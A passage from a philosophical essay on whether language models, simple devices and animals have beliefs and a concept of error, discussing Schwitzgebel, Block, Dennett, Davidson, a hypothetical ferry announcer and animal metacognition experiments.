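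Being ready to check oneself falls between overwriting an entry and thinking about error in general. Ryle says that people learn to act as their own referees. A trained player doesn't think about the whistle throughout the game but is ready to stop when it blows, and people are similarly ready to check themselves. This readiness takes more than a rule for replacing one time with another, but someone could have it before she could explain what a false belief is.

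It is less clear which expectations apply to an announcer. It talks like an adult, so passengers naturally expect it to tell them if it has given them the wrong time. Version 1 fails to meet that expectation, which people don't have of a toddler. Passengers' expectations may affect which description of the device is most useful to them, but they don't change which dispositions it has.

### Belief with an asterisk

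Schwitzgebel discusses language models in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. By superficialism about belief he means the view that what someone believes depends only on readily observed facts, and not on how the brain or machine works underneath. He counts Dennett's view, on which beliefs are what best explains behaviour, as another example. Schwitzgebel's own "surface" includes conscious experience, so he can't say whether a model believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. To avoid that problem he introduces "belief*", which requires only the dispositions to behave and the cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of them. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

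- it consistently says so when asked
- it often says so when this is relevant to something else it is writing
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know
- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing
- these dispositions are fairly stable, unless it receives evidence that Paris isn't the capital

None of these conditions mentions a concept of truth or error. They require answers that fit together, and in early 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models generally didn't meet them. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave the atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. However, he thought belief* might already be appropriate for common knowledge, such as the capital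 of France. Models have become far more capable, so this example is weak evidence about current ones, but anyone can ask them the same kind of question.

He also imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone moves them, and at pill time the robot goes to the drawer, says "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?", and starts a search. People will naturally say that it thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk eventually, so that the word "believe" will literally apply to such robots. But as he uses "belief" now, a robot without conscious experiences is at best an in-between case, however well it behaves.

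Schwitzgebel's reason is that we care about what other people privately feel and think as well as what they do. This is a good reason to include surprise and doubt among the dispositions that make up a friend's belief. It is less clearly a reason to deny that a robot searching for lost pills has a full belief about where they were, and he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of his view.

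### Agreeing and believing

In *Conscious Belief* (1978), the British philosopher D. H. Mellor took a belief to be a disposition that shows in what a person does, given what she wants. He rejected the idea that belief is a disposition to assent, which is tempting because people often answer "yes" when asked whether they believe something. Assent is conscious, and he argued that to assent to something is to believe that one believes it. A passenger can therefore believe that the ferry leaves at 9:40, and walk to the quay in time, without assenting to anything. She can also sincerely assent to something she does not believe, if she is wrong about her own beliefs.

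If Mellor is right, a disposition to assent is part of having a belief about oneself, and seems out of place on a list of dispositions for a belief about a ferry. Schwitzgebel can accept much of this. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they weren't. He distinguishes such a person's judgement at a given moment from her belief, which may change only gradually and with effort. He still counts her sincere judgement among the dispositions that go with believing in equality, but since she lacks many of the others, he places her somewhere between believing in it and not believing in it.

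Small children are also a problem for Mellor's account of assent. If all assent is a belief about one's own beliefs, then Stich's toddlers, who can't yet answer questions about belief, either already have the concept of belief or aren't really assenting when they say "yes". It seems simpler to say that a toddler says "yes" because she takes it to be raining, which is also why she takes off her boots.

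Mellor's warning still applies to speakers that only talk. We can check a passenger's "yes" against what she does on the quay, but version 1 does nothing else that we could check its announcements against.

### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that has all the right dispositions to speak. A very large team writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite, because people can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. The interrogator replies, then the machine finds the conversations that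 begin with those three sentences, and so on.

Such a machine could say that the ferry leaves at 9:40. If the interrogator replied that it had left at 9:25, the machine could apologise, withdraw its advice about the bus and warn him about the afternoon sailings, because somebody on the team had written that conversation. So it has the first disposition in the table and the verbal ones in the lower half. Block still says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having any thought or reason, so if he is right, the machine doesn't believe anything about the ferry.

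Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many strings. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe could store one string, there would be too few particles to store every string of six sentences. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

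Shieber (2006) thinks that typed conversation can still be good evidence of intelligence if we ask for statistical rather than logical proof and make modest assumptions about which machines could exist. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he estimates that a machine the size of the universe could store enough for less than a minute of conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that a real machine is holding a long conversation by looking up a stored one, but it doesn't save the claim that thinking is only a matter of having the right verbal dispositions.

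Schwitzgebel can say that Block's machine lacks the felt dispositions, but that doesn't help with belief*. Block argues that a robot could work the same way with stored sensory inputs and movements, and such a robot would have all the dispositions that belief* requires. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, accepts a similar result for thought. He imagines a set of spreadsheets that runs a human body by looking up what to do next, and he argues that a system's cognition depends on how its outputs relate to its inputs, whatever happens in between.

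Block's verdict seems more plausible, partly because of what it would take to change the departure time the machine gives. If the engineers change 9:40 to 9:25 in version 2's table, every answer that uses the entry changes with it. Block's machine has no single entry for the departure time, so somebody would have to rewrite every conversation in which the time mattered. Its replies agree with one another only because the people who wrote them had a consistent idea of when the ferry left. That is a reason to attribute the belief to the writers and not to the machine. Someone who thinks that only dispositions matter can't use this reason, because it concerns how the machine produces its replies.

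### Machines that work out their answers

Block denies that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it, but a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. He compares his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability at chess. Block thinks his machine's internal processing isn't rich enough for intelligence, though he admits he can't say exactly what that richness is.

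Block is also doubtful about some machines that do a great deal of computing. One calculates where every particle in a philosopher's body will go next and makes a robot move accordingly. Block thinks it arguably isn't doing philosophy, only working out the paths of particles, but he says his argument is incomplete. This example is much less convincing than the stored conversations, because nobody thought of the robot's replies in advance and the machine has to work through a detailed model of the philosopher to reach them. Block also accepts that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, so he can't object to computation as such.

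Language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity for memorising and produce text that wasn't in their training data. A sceptic can still suspect that they only fill in gaps between familiar examples and fail on problems too unlike those examples. Millière and Buckner take this worry seriously, but they reject the argument that a model trained to predict text can do nothing else. They recommend testing models on carefully controlled new problems and studying their internal mechanisms. Those mechanisms might resemble a vast collection of separate responses, or a single state might affect many different answers, as one entry does in the announcer's table.

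## Belief as what best explains behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that is well explained by attributing them. A passenger who talks to the announcer for ten minutes can't tell whether it draws on a single table or on thousands of stored replies, but she can still predict what it will say by asking what it believes and what it is trying to do. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds a bold conjecture of this kind in both Dennett and Davidson: there is no gap between our best judgements about what someone believes and wants, and the truth about it. The best judgements are those of an ideal interpreter, so the passenger can still be wrong about what the announcer believes or wants.

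Schwitzgebel starts from a list of dispositions for each belief. Interpretationists take all of a system's behaviour together and look for the beliefs and desires that make most sense of it. Their procedure is roughly this:

1. Observe what the system does, and in what circumstances.
2. Assume that it is more or less rational, so that it mostly draws the obvious conclusions and does what it thinks will get it what it wants.
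3. Assign it the beliefs and desires that such a system ought to have in its position.
4. Predict what it will do.
5. If the prediction fails, revise the assignment. If no assignment works, stop treating the system as a believer.

For example, a man runs along the quay with a suitcase at 9:20. We suppose he wants to catch the Holm ferry and believes it is about to leave, so we expect him to run to its berth. Instead he runs past it and hands the suitcase to a woman in another queue. We now suppose he believed she had forgotten it.

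In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig defends the second step against the objection that it is too generous, since psychologists have found that people reason badly. In one experiment he describes, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as possible to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Many choose E and 5. The right choice is E and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule and nothing behind the 5 could. Ludwig replies that we can recognise this as a mistake in logic only if we already see the subjects as largely reasonable people who are responding sensibly to the task, rather than doing something unrelated to it.

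### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we ignore what it is made of and assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it will do, given what it ought to believe and want. For example, if we treat a chess computer as wanting to win and believing that it would lose a rook by taking our knight, we can predict that it won't take the knight.

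Dennett's main rule for assigning beliefs is to assume that a system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The rule doesn't cover false beliefs, which need a special explanation that relies mostly on true beliefs. For example, a passenger wrongly believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40 because she correctly believes that this time was announced over the loudspeaker and that the port staff have no reason to deceive her. When assigning desires, we start with the obvious ones, such as the desires for food, comfort and survival.

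Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, in a great many cases, is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies the strategy even to clams and trees. In his examples, a clam that believes there is danger about keeps its shell closed until something convinces it that the danger has passed, and a gardener in a place where spring storms come late should plant apple trees that are slow to conclude that winter is over. Dennett admits that some of these attributions are metaphors or worse, but he thinks sorting the real believers from the things we merely find useful to treat as believers would be an endless job. He would rather ask why the strategy works as well as it does in each case.

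### Two unknowns in one utterance

Davidson's interpreter has a harder task, because she must also work out what a speaker's words mean. In radical interpretation, she begins with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs. According to Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson assumes that the interpreter can tell when a speaker holds a sentence true. But people do so partly because of what the sentence means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to find both. Davidson's solution, adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on decisions, is to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other.

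She does this by assuming that the speaker's beliefs mostly agree with her own, which is a version of the principle of charity. Ludwig traces the principle to W. V. Quine, who gave translators the milder advice that if a statement seems startlingly false, they have probably misunderstood the language. Davidson's version has two parts, coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational. Correspondence requires her to assume that his simplest remarks are mostly true and are about the things around him that prompt them.

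Take the sailor who called out "brok" whenever a ferry came in, and then called it out at a coal barge in fog. At least three combinations of meaning and belief fit his calls:

| "Brok" means | What he believes when a ferry comes in | What he believes when the barge comes in |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | A ferry is coming (true) | A ferry is coming (false) |
| ferry, or barge in fog | A ferry is coming (true) | A barge is coming in fog (true) |
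| barge | A barge is coming (false) | A barge is coming (true) |

Charity rules out the last row, which would make him wrong every day, in daylight, about something right in front of him. To choose between the other rows, the visitor has to watch what else he does. If he puts out the passenger gangway and pulls it back when he sees the coal, he took the barge for a ferry, and "brok" means "ferry". If he goes to fetch a shovel, he knew what was coming, and the second row fits better. If he put out the gangway, she should choose the first row even though the second gives him more true beliefs, because charity favours mistakes we can understand, and anyone might mistake a barge for a ferry in fog.

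Sometimes two schemes will fit everything a person says and does equally well. Ellis explains that, for Davidson, each scheme then captures everything there is to capture, so no further fact, known or unknown, makes one of them the correct one. Dennett agrees, but thinks this hardly ever happens with people in practice. He borrows a comparison with codes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who points out that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to make sense when deciphered in two unrelated ways. Version 1 of the announcer has only one form of sentence, so it is like a very short message, and two unrelated schemes could more easily fit it.

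### Must a believer be able to interpret others?

Interpreting a clam takes some notion of truth, because we have to work out which truths about its surroundings it has had a chance to pick up. But only the interpreter needs that notion. If the clam stays shut after the crab has gone, a biologist can say that it falsely believes it is still in danger. Dennett's rules don't require the clam to have any view about whether its beliefs are true, so a system with no idea of truth or error can be a believer.

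Davidson accepts much of the same procedure but thinks that only a creature that can interpret others has beliefs. An observer can explain a clam's errors, as well as a sailor's, by attributing beliefs, so Davidson needs a separate argument to exclude the clam. He argues that belief requires a concept of truth, which in turn requires a language.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the procedure itself. The visitor could work out what the sailor believes even if the sailor had never tried to work out what anyone else believed. Ellis objects more generally that Davidson says little to justify his starting point, the view that interpretation reveals what belief is, and that what he does say takes this view for granted. Davidson at first held that all understanding of speech involves radical interpretation, even between speakers of the same language. That would have made the procedure part of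 everyday life, but he later gave this claim up. Ellis concludes only that Davidson hasn't supported his starting point, not that it is wrong.

In a note, Dennett distinguishes belief from "opinion", a sophisticated state that depends on language and is roughly a bet that a particular sentence is true. This narrows his disagreement with Davidson. Much of what Davidson says about belief is plausible for opinions, and both philosophers could agree that clams have no opinions while still disagreeing about whether the clam believes anything. If the aim is to explain why the shell stays closed, Dennett seems to be right, because adding that the clam knows it might be mistaken doesn't improve the explanation.

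### Beliefs against the rule table

In work on language models, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have made the idea of a best explanation more definite. Their version of interpretationism, as reported in *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), requires that a theory that attributes beliefs and desires to a model score best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. A prediction can meet one of these criteria and fail another. "It will say something about ferries" is an accurate prediction about the announcer, but not a precise one. A calculation of the path of every electron in its circuits might be both accurate and precise, but it wouldn't be tractable, because nobody could finish it in time to use it.

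For each version of the announcer, an interpreter can compare a theory about its beliefs with the engineers' rules. Suppose she says that version 1 believes the Holm ferry leaves at 9:40 and wants passengers to catch it. Her theory predicts the announcements correctly all winter. In May, she uses it to predict that the device will change its announcement, or at least hesitate, when people shout that the ferry has gone. The rule "find the row and fill the gap" correctly predicts that the device will go on saying 9:40, and anyone can learn it in a minute. She could save her theory by adding that the device believes nobody is shouting, but she would be making up beliefs to fit what she already knew it would do.

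With version 2 she does better. She can even account for the morning with the gull, because a rational agent relying only on the sensor should believe that the ferry left at 9:10. But the engineers' rules are just as accurate, nearly as short, and more precise, since they also give the exact words of each announcement. Talk of beliefs is useful to a passenger who hasn't seen the manual, but an engineer learns nothing new from it.

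Adding more answers of the same kind wouldn't change this. With 30 ferries and 40 buses, passengers could ask about 1,200 connections, but an engineer can predict every answer from 70 times and a single rule for comparing them. Attributing beliefs becomes useful when the questions are too varied for a short set of rules to cover. One passenger asks version 3 whether he has time to go back for a pushchair, and another asks whether to take her grandmother on the early boat or the late one. We can predict the gist of both answers by supposing that version 3 believes the ferry leaves at 9:25 and wants its passengers to have a manageable journey. Engineers who have the whole program may be unable to predict the answers as well without running it.

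We can predict mistakes with the same method. If a prankster in a port uniform tells version 3 that the bus drivers on Holm are on strike, we can expect it to suggest taxis, tell hikers to start from the harbour, and advise a man with heavy luggage to wait until tomorrow. A single false belief explains all this bad advice.

An interpreter can also test whether attributing a concept of error helps to explain a system's behaviour. If version 3 understands that the winter timetable misled it, we should expect it to distrust the afternoon times too, and it does. The bus-booking device acts on whatever people tell it and never considers that it was wrong. Attributing beliefs about ferries and buses to it would help us predict its bookings, but attributing the thought "I was wrong" would lead us to expect warnings that it never gives. If the best theory of a system's behaviour settles what it believes,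 this device has beliefs but no concept of error.

The interpreter must also decide which behaviour to attribute to a single believer. In a comment on pauldfr's blog, Goldstein writes that he and Lederman treat each conversation with a language model as roughly a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires that fits the whole model. On this view, two conversations that contradict each other may be no more puzzling than two people who disagree.

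### Lecterns and thermostats

Interpretationism can seem to let far too many things count as having beliefs. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would fit the fact that it stays put. He replies that this doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

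Thermostats are harder to dismiss as believers, since they do something. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Pure interpretationism holds that a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. Supplemented interpretationism adds conditions, and *AI Wellbeing* gives the example of Dennett's condition that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Thermostats fail this test, and so do versions 1 and 2.

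In *True Believers*, though, Dennett is more relaxed about thermostats. He goes along with the idea that one might have half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Then he takes most of their content away. A thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers, and the same control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. So at most it believes that some A is too F, and that to change this it should do K. (Version 2's table, which could just as well record the dives of a seal, is in the same position.)

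Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes, so its states are more definitely about heat and this room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. So only the poorest kind of belief is easy to have. This is a fair reply, but it means that asking how much a system's beliefs can be about is often more useful than asking whether it has beliefs.

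Jonathan Bennett suggests a sharper test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat does badly on this test because the bending of one metal strip explains every time it closes the switch. The same is true of version 2, which has a single sensor.

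### What the Martians would miss

Another objection to comparing rival explanations is that the result depends on what the observer knows. Version 2 seems like a believer to a passenger, but not to an engineer who knows its rules. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles, without mentioning beliefs. If a system is a believer only when its observers need the intentional stance, then we aren't believers from the Martians' point of view.

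Dennett answers that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict every movement of his finger on the dial and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, he says, they have missed a real pattern.

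He also imagines a contest in prediction between a human and a Martian. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human, who hears her side of the call, predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success would look like magic to him.

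This shows that the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but not that it is the only one. Dennett allows that two cultures with different interests might attribute different beliefs to the same person. How well each scheme predicts that person's behaviour would still be a matter of fact. That is probably enough to show that people have beliefs, since their behaviour supports the intentional stance whoever is watching. It is less help in deciding whether version 2 does. If tractability counts, we have to ask for whom the theory must be tractable, and the passenger and the engineer will give different answers. An interpretationist could fix the standard by choosing an interpreter who knows the engineers' rules. Version 2 then has no beliefs, but that result depends on the choice of interpreter.

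### The same pattern from different mechanisms

Dennett thinks it is normal for two systems to behave alike for different reasons. Many different devices can serve as a spark plug, and anyone who thought only one could do the job would misunderstand engines. He separates the pattern in people's behaviour, which he thinks is beyond doubt, from the hypothesis that their brains contain a matching pattern of sentence-like states, one for each belief. He expects some loose version of the hypothesis to prove correct, but he doesn't think belief depends on it.

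He adds that a system's behaviour limits what mechanism could produce it. Making a system even slightly more versatile tends to multiply its internal complexity, until the program is too big for the largest computer. Anything compact that copes with many kinds of situation must therefore represent them economically. This is a further reason to doubt that any real system works like Block's machine with its stored replies. If such a machine existed, a pure interpretationist would have to count it as a believer. A supplemented interpretationist could exclude it by requiring, say, that a single inner state contribute to many different answers. This seems the better choice, although it gives up the claim that behaviour alone determines whether a system has beliefs.

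Acting raises a similar problem, because a good actor behaves much like the person he plays. An interpreter can usually work out what a human actor believes by watching him for longer. For example, the man who cried on stage that the ferry was sinking takes the ferry home after the play. Berger and Dung discuss the problem for language models that may be playing a character. They use David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for a state that meets the interpretationist's standard, whether or not it is really a belief, so even people who reject interpretationism can use the term.

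## Animals with and without trained words

We don't suspect a dog of playing a character, and because it doesn't speak, it can't be repeating answers copied from people who knew them. Animals therefore let us look for sensitivity to error without speech, and the few that have learned words show how much words add.

### The dog at the wrong tree

In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), the philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm held that we can say the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, but not that it has the thought "The cat is up the oak".

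Davidson replied in *Rational Animals* that even the claim that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak is doubtful. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. We don't know how to decide whether the dog thinks the cat is up the oldest tree, just as we didn't know what to say about the dog whose master was president of the bank.

Williams discusses a similar dog in *Deciding to Believe*. The dog's master happens to be the President of the United States. When he comes in, we would say that the dog takes him for its master, but not that it takes him for the President. The concept of a master is also fairly sophisticated, so it would be odd to explain this by saying that the dog has mastered that concept but not the concept of a President. Williams suggests that we choose "master" because much of the dog's behaviour depends on whether someone is its master, and almost none on whether someone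 is President.

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) thinks this difficulty goes deeper. Fido, a dog, sees his master bury a meaty bone and later digs at the right spot. We would explain a man's trip to the fridge by his belief that it has beer in it, and Fido's digging seems to need the same sort of explanation. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they are for. He would ignore the collar bone of a blue whale and chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya. We wouldn't credit a person that ignorant with beliefs about bones.

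The philosopher David Armstrong hoped that animal psychologists would discover what a dog's concepts are. Stich supposes that they draw up a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that make a dog, Fido, react as he does to bones. Even then, he argues, we couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, since only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. Stich concludes that we can say what someone believes only if most of their beliefs on the subject are like ours. On whether animals have beliefs, he agrees with his young son, who said, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Animals have states that work like beliefs but have no content we can state, and our ordinary concept of belief doesn't tell us whether such states count.

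Stich points out that we can't call a belief true or false if we can't say what is believed, which would mean that animals can't be mistaken either. But Malcolm's dog seems to be a counterexample. Its state may be about a cat, prey, or the thing that ran away, and about an oak or just that tall thing there. The dog is wrong on every reading, because nothing of the kind is up that tree. Whether an animal is mistaken depends on the exact content only in some cases. When Fido chews the plastic bone, he is mistaken if he took it for part of an animal, but not if he took it for something good to chew.

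In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers adds that we can describe a thought from outside without being able to share it. We don't know how an ape thinks of termites, but we can say that she believes of the termites in that mound that they are there. Any thoughts Einstein had that nobody else could follow were still thoughts.

### A parrot, a bonobo and some chimpanzees

Around 1900, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching its questioners, who moved their heads slightly when it reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans couldn't give it. Anyone who tests an animal's words has to rule out such cues.

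The American psychologist Irene Pepperberg worked with Alex, an African grey parrot, from 1977 until his death in 2007. Alex learned to name about fifty objects and to answer questions about their colour, shape, material and number. In one test, he was shown two objects and asked "What's same?" For a blue wooden square and a blue paper triangle, the right answer was "colour". Alex answered correctly in roughly three-quarters of these trials, compared with the third expected from guessing among three answers. He was right in about 80% of trials on many other tasks. His main trainer sat with her back to him, not knowing what he was looking at, and repeated aloud the word she heard.

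Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to understand spoken English and to use a keyboard of symbols. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests. Most combined words in ways he hadn't heard before, such as a request to make a toy dog bite a toy snake. He carried out about 72% correctly, and a two-year-old girl carried out 66% of the same requests correctly. For much of the test, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror, and the people in the room wore headphones so that they couldn't give the answer away.

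Apes trained in sign language have a weaker record. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, notes that when researchers checked some published "conversations" with a signing chimpanzee against videotapes, the two matched poorly. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, concluded from his own tapes in 1979 that Nim mostly signed when a teacher prompted him, and often repeated what the teacher had just signed. Bennett was more impressed by David Premack's chimpanzees, which placed coloured plastic shapes on a board in a fixed order. The chimpanzees learned to form new sentences that were true of what was in front of them, and to obey new instructions.

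These results show that an animal can use words correctly without a trainer's cues. They are less informative about whether it can treat a statement as wrong. Premack's best-known pupil, Sarah, could answer "no" with a plastic shape when he asked whether two different objects were the same. That is a kind of denial, but it was also one of two answers he had taught her to give. He and Ann Premack remarked that she never asked questions. Alex said "no" to things he didn't want, and he is said to have asked "What color?" in front of a mirror. Pepperberg also recalled him telling a younger parrot to "talk clearly". If Alex meant it, he was correcting the other bird's pronunciation, as Norman's van driver might have checked his own, not a factual mistake.

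None of these tests checked whether an animal would object to a false statement, the way a two-year-old does when she shouts "No! Cat gone!" at her uncle. The trainers asked questions, gave instructions and rewarded the right response.

### What the symbols were for

In 1978, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported an experiment with two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. One had food in a container he couldn't open without a tool, and the other had the tools. The first used a symbol to ask for the right tool, and the second handed it over. The researchers concluded that the animals understood the communicative function of their symbols.

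Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, admired the experiment because the chimpanzees dealt with each other, which removed the suspicion that a human partner was helping, and because they had to work out how to open something rather than what the experimenter wanted. But he rejected the conclusion. He argued that the chimpanzees used the symbols like requests, to get someone to do something, whereas people make statements to get someone to believe something. To say that Sherman meant to tell Austin what he wanted, we would have to credit Sherman with a belief about what Austin would believe about Sherman's desire. His behaviour shows only that he wanted Austin to bring the rake. Kanzi's use of his keyboard fits this description too, since his own trainers counted about 96% of what he produced as requests.

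Someone who asks for a rake and receives a sponge has not said anything false, so animals that mostly ask for things have little use for the distinction between true and false. Premack's chimpanzees did form true sentences, but Bennett points out that these always described what was in front of them, never the past or things in general. In *Rationality*, he had imagined a creature called the Describer, which quickly and accurately describes whatever is in front of it but can do nothing else with language. He thought it was more like an elaborate thermometer than like one of us, and he came to see the trained chimpanzees as real Describers.

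This restriction matters for error, because admitting a mistake usually means talking about the past. Version 3 of the announcer does this when it takes back an earlier announcement. A Describer could replace "ferry here" with "ferry gone", but it couldn't say that its earlier statement had been false. This doesn't show that the Describer couldn't think so. Bennett admits he doesn't know what connects having a thought about the past with being able to express it.

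Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes what would show that an animal wants to affect what others believe, and not just what they do. Suppose that when it calls, some companions run and others freeze, climb or dig, and each response makes sense for an animal in that position that has learned of a predator. We could credit the caller with a long list of wishes about who should do what, but it would be simpler to say that it wants them to know about the predator. It would be simpler still to say that it wants them not to be eaten, so Bennett thinks the others must also be able to use the information for several different purposes. He no longer accepts the rule that we should always prefer the less sophisticated explanation. If two explanations predict different behaviour, he says, we should look for that behaviour.

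In an experiment that Roskies cites in her survey of the evidence, Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) let a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one behind a barrier where the high-ranking chimpanzee couldn't see it. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the hidden piece. This suggests that they kept track of what a rival could see, though Bennett warns that such an animal may be thinking only about what stands between the rival and the food.

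Roskies also draws on monkey studies by Marc Hauser, though her main argument doesn't depend on them. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated or falsified data in several studies, and the journal *Cognition* had already retracted his 2002 paper on tamarins. Claims about monkeys that rest only on his laboratory's work therefore need independent support, although these findings don't discredit all of that work.

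### Declining a hard trial

An animal that can't say it is unsure may still be able to act on its uncertainty. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this by giving animals a difficult choice and a way to avoid it.

| Animal | Task | Alternative to answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin (J. David Smith and colleagues, 1995) | Decide whether a tone is at 2,100 hertz or lower | A third paddle, which brings an easy trial | It used the paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz |
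| Rhesus monkeys (Robert Hampton, 2001) | Pick out a picture seen some time earlier | Skip the test for a less attractive food | They skipped more tests after long delays, and did better on tests they chose than on tests they had to take |
| Rats (Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal, 2007) | Decide whether a noise was short or long | Skip the test for a smaller reward | They skipped more tests when the noise was of middling length |

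The animals may have noticed when they were likely to be wrong, but both results have other possible explanations. The dolphin could have learned to press one paddle for high tones, another for low tones and the third for tones in between, without any view of how well it was doing. The rats received six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for skipping. A rat that guessed at random would get three pellets on average, and one that was right 60% of the time would get 3.6. Skipping therefore never gave a rat more pellets on average than guessing would have, so the rats that skipped may simply have preferred a certain reward.

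Hampton's monkeys are harder to explain in this way. After the picture had gone and before the choices appeared, they had to decide whether to take the test, so there was nothing on the screen that they could have learned to avoid. They must have responded to something inside them, perhaps a faint memory. But an animal can respond to a faint memory without thinking that it might be wrong, just as it can respond to hunger without thinking about its stomach. Similarly, engineers could make the announcer call a member of staff whenever the signal from its sensor was weak.

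Other tests let the animal look for information it lacks. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of several tubes, and chimpanzees and orangutans bent down to look inside more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. The apes may have known that they didn't know where it was, or they may have just kept searching until they saw food.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, had chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward in its place. Chimpanzees accepted this offer more often if they hadn't been able to see which cup held the food. When they never saw the food hidden, they accepted more often if there were more places it could be, so the effect didn't depend on whether they had seen it hidden. When they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they changed their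 choice accordingly.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees distinguish a guess from a safe choice. The paper's title goes a little further. A woman who prefers five pounds to a coin toss for eight is thinking about the coin, and doesn't have to consider whether any of her beliefs are false. A chimpanzee might likewise treat the cup as a poor bet without forming a belief about it that could be wrong.

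### The stone in the box

Suppose a sailor tells a passenger that the ferry has left. If she then sees it in its berth, she has evidence that he was wrong, and philosophers say that this overrides her earlier evidence. If she learns instead that he was looking at another pier, she has no new evidence about where the ferry is, but she has lost her reason to believe him. Philosophers say that this undermines her evidence. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* explains that people often respond to overriding evidence without reflection. Someone who expects tomatoes in the pantry and finds none doesn't have to consider what the evidence is or how strong it is. Responding to undermining evidence seems to require more, because a person has to connect a belief with their reason for holding it.

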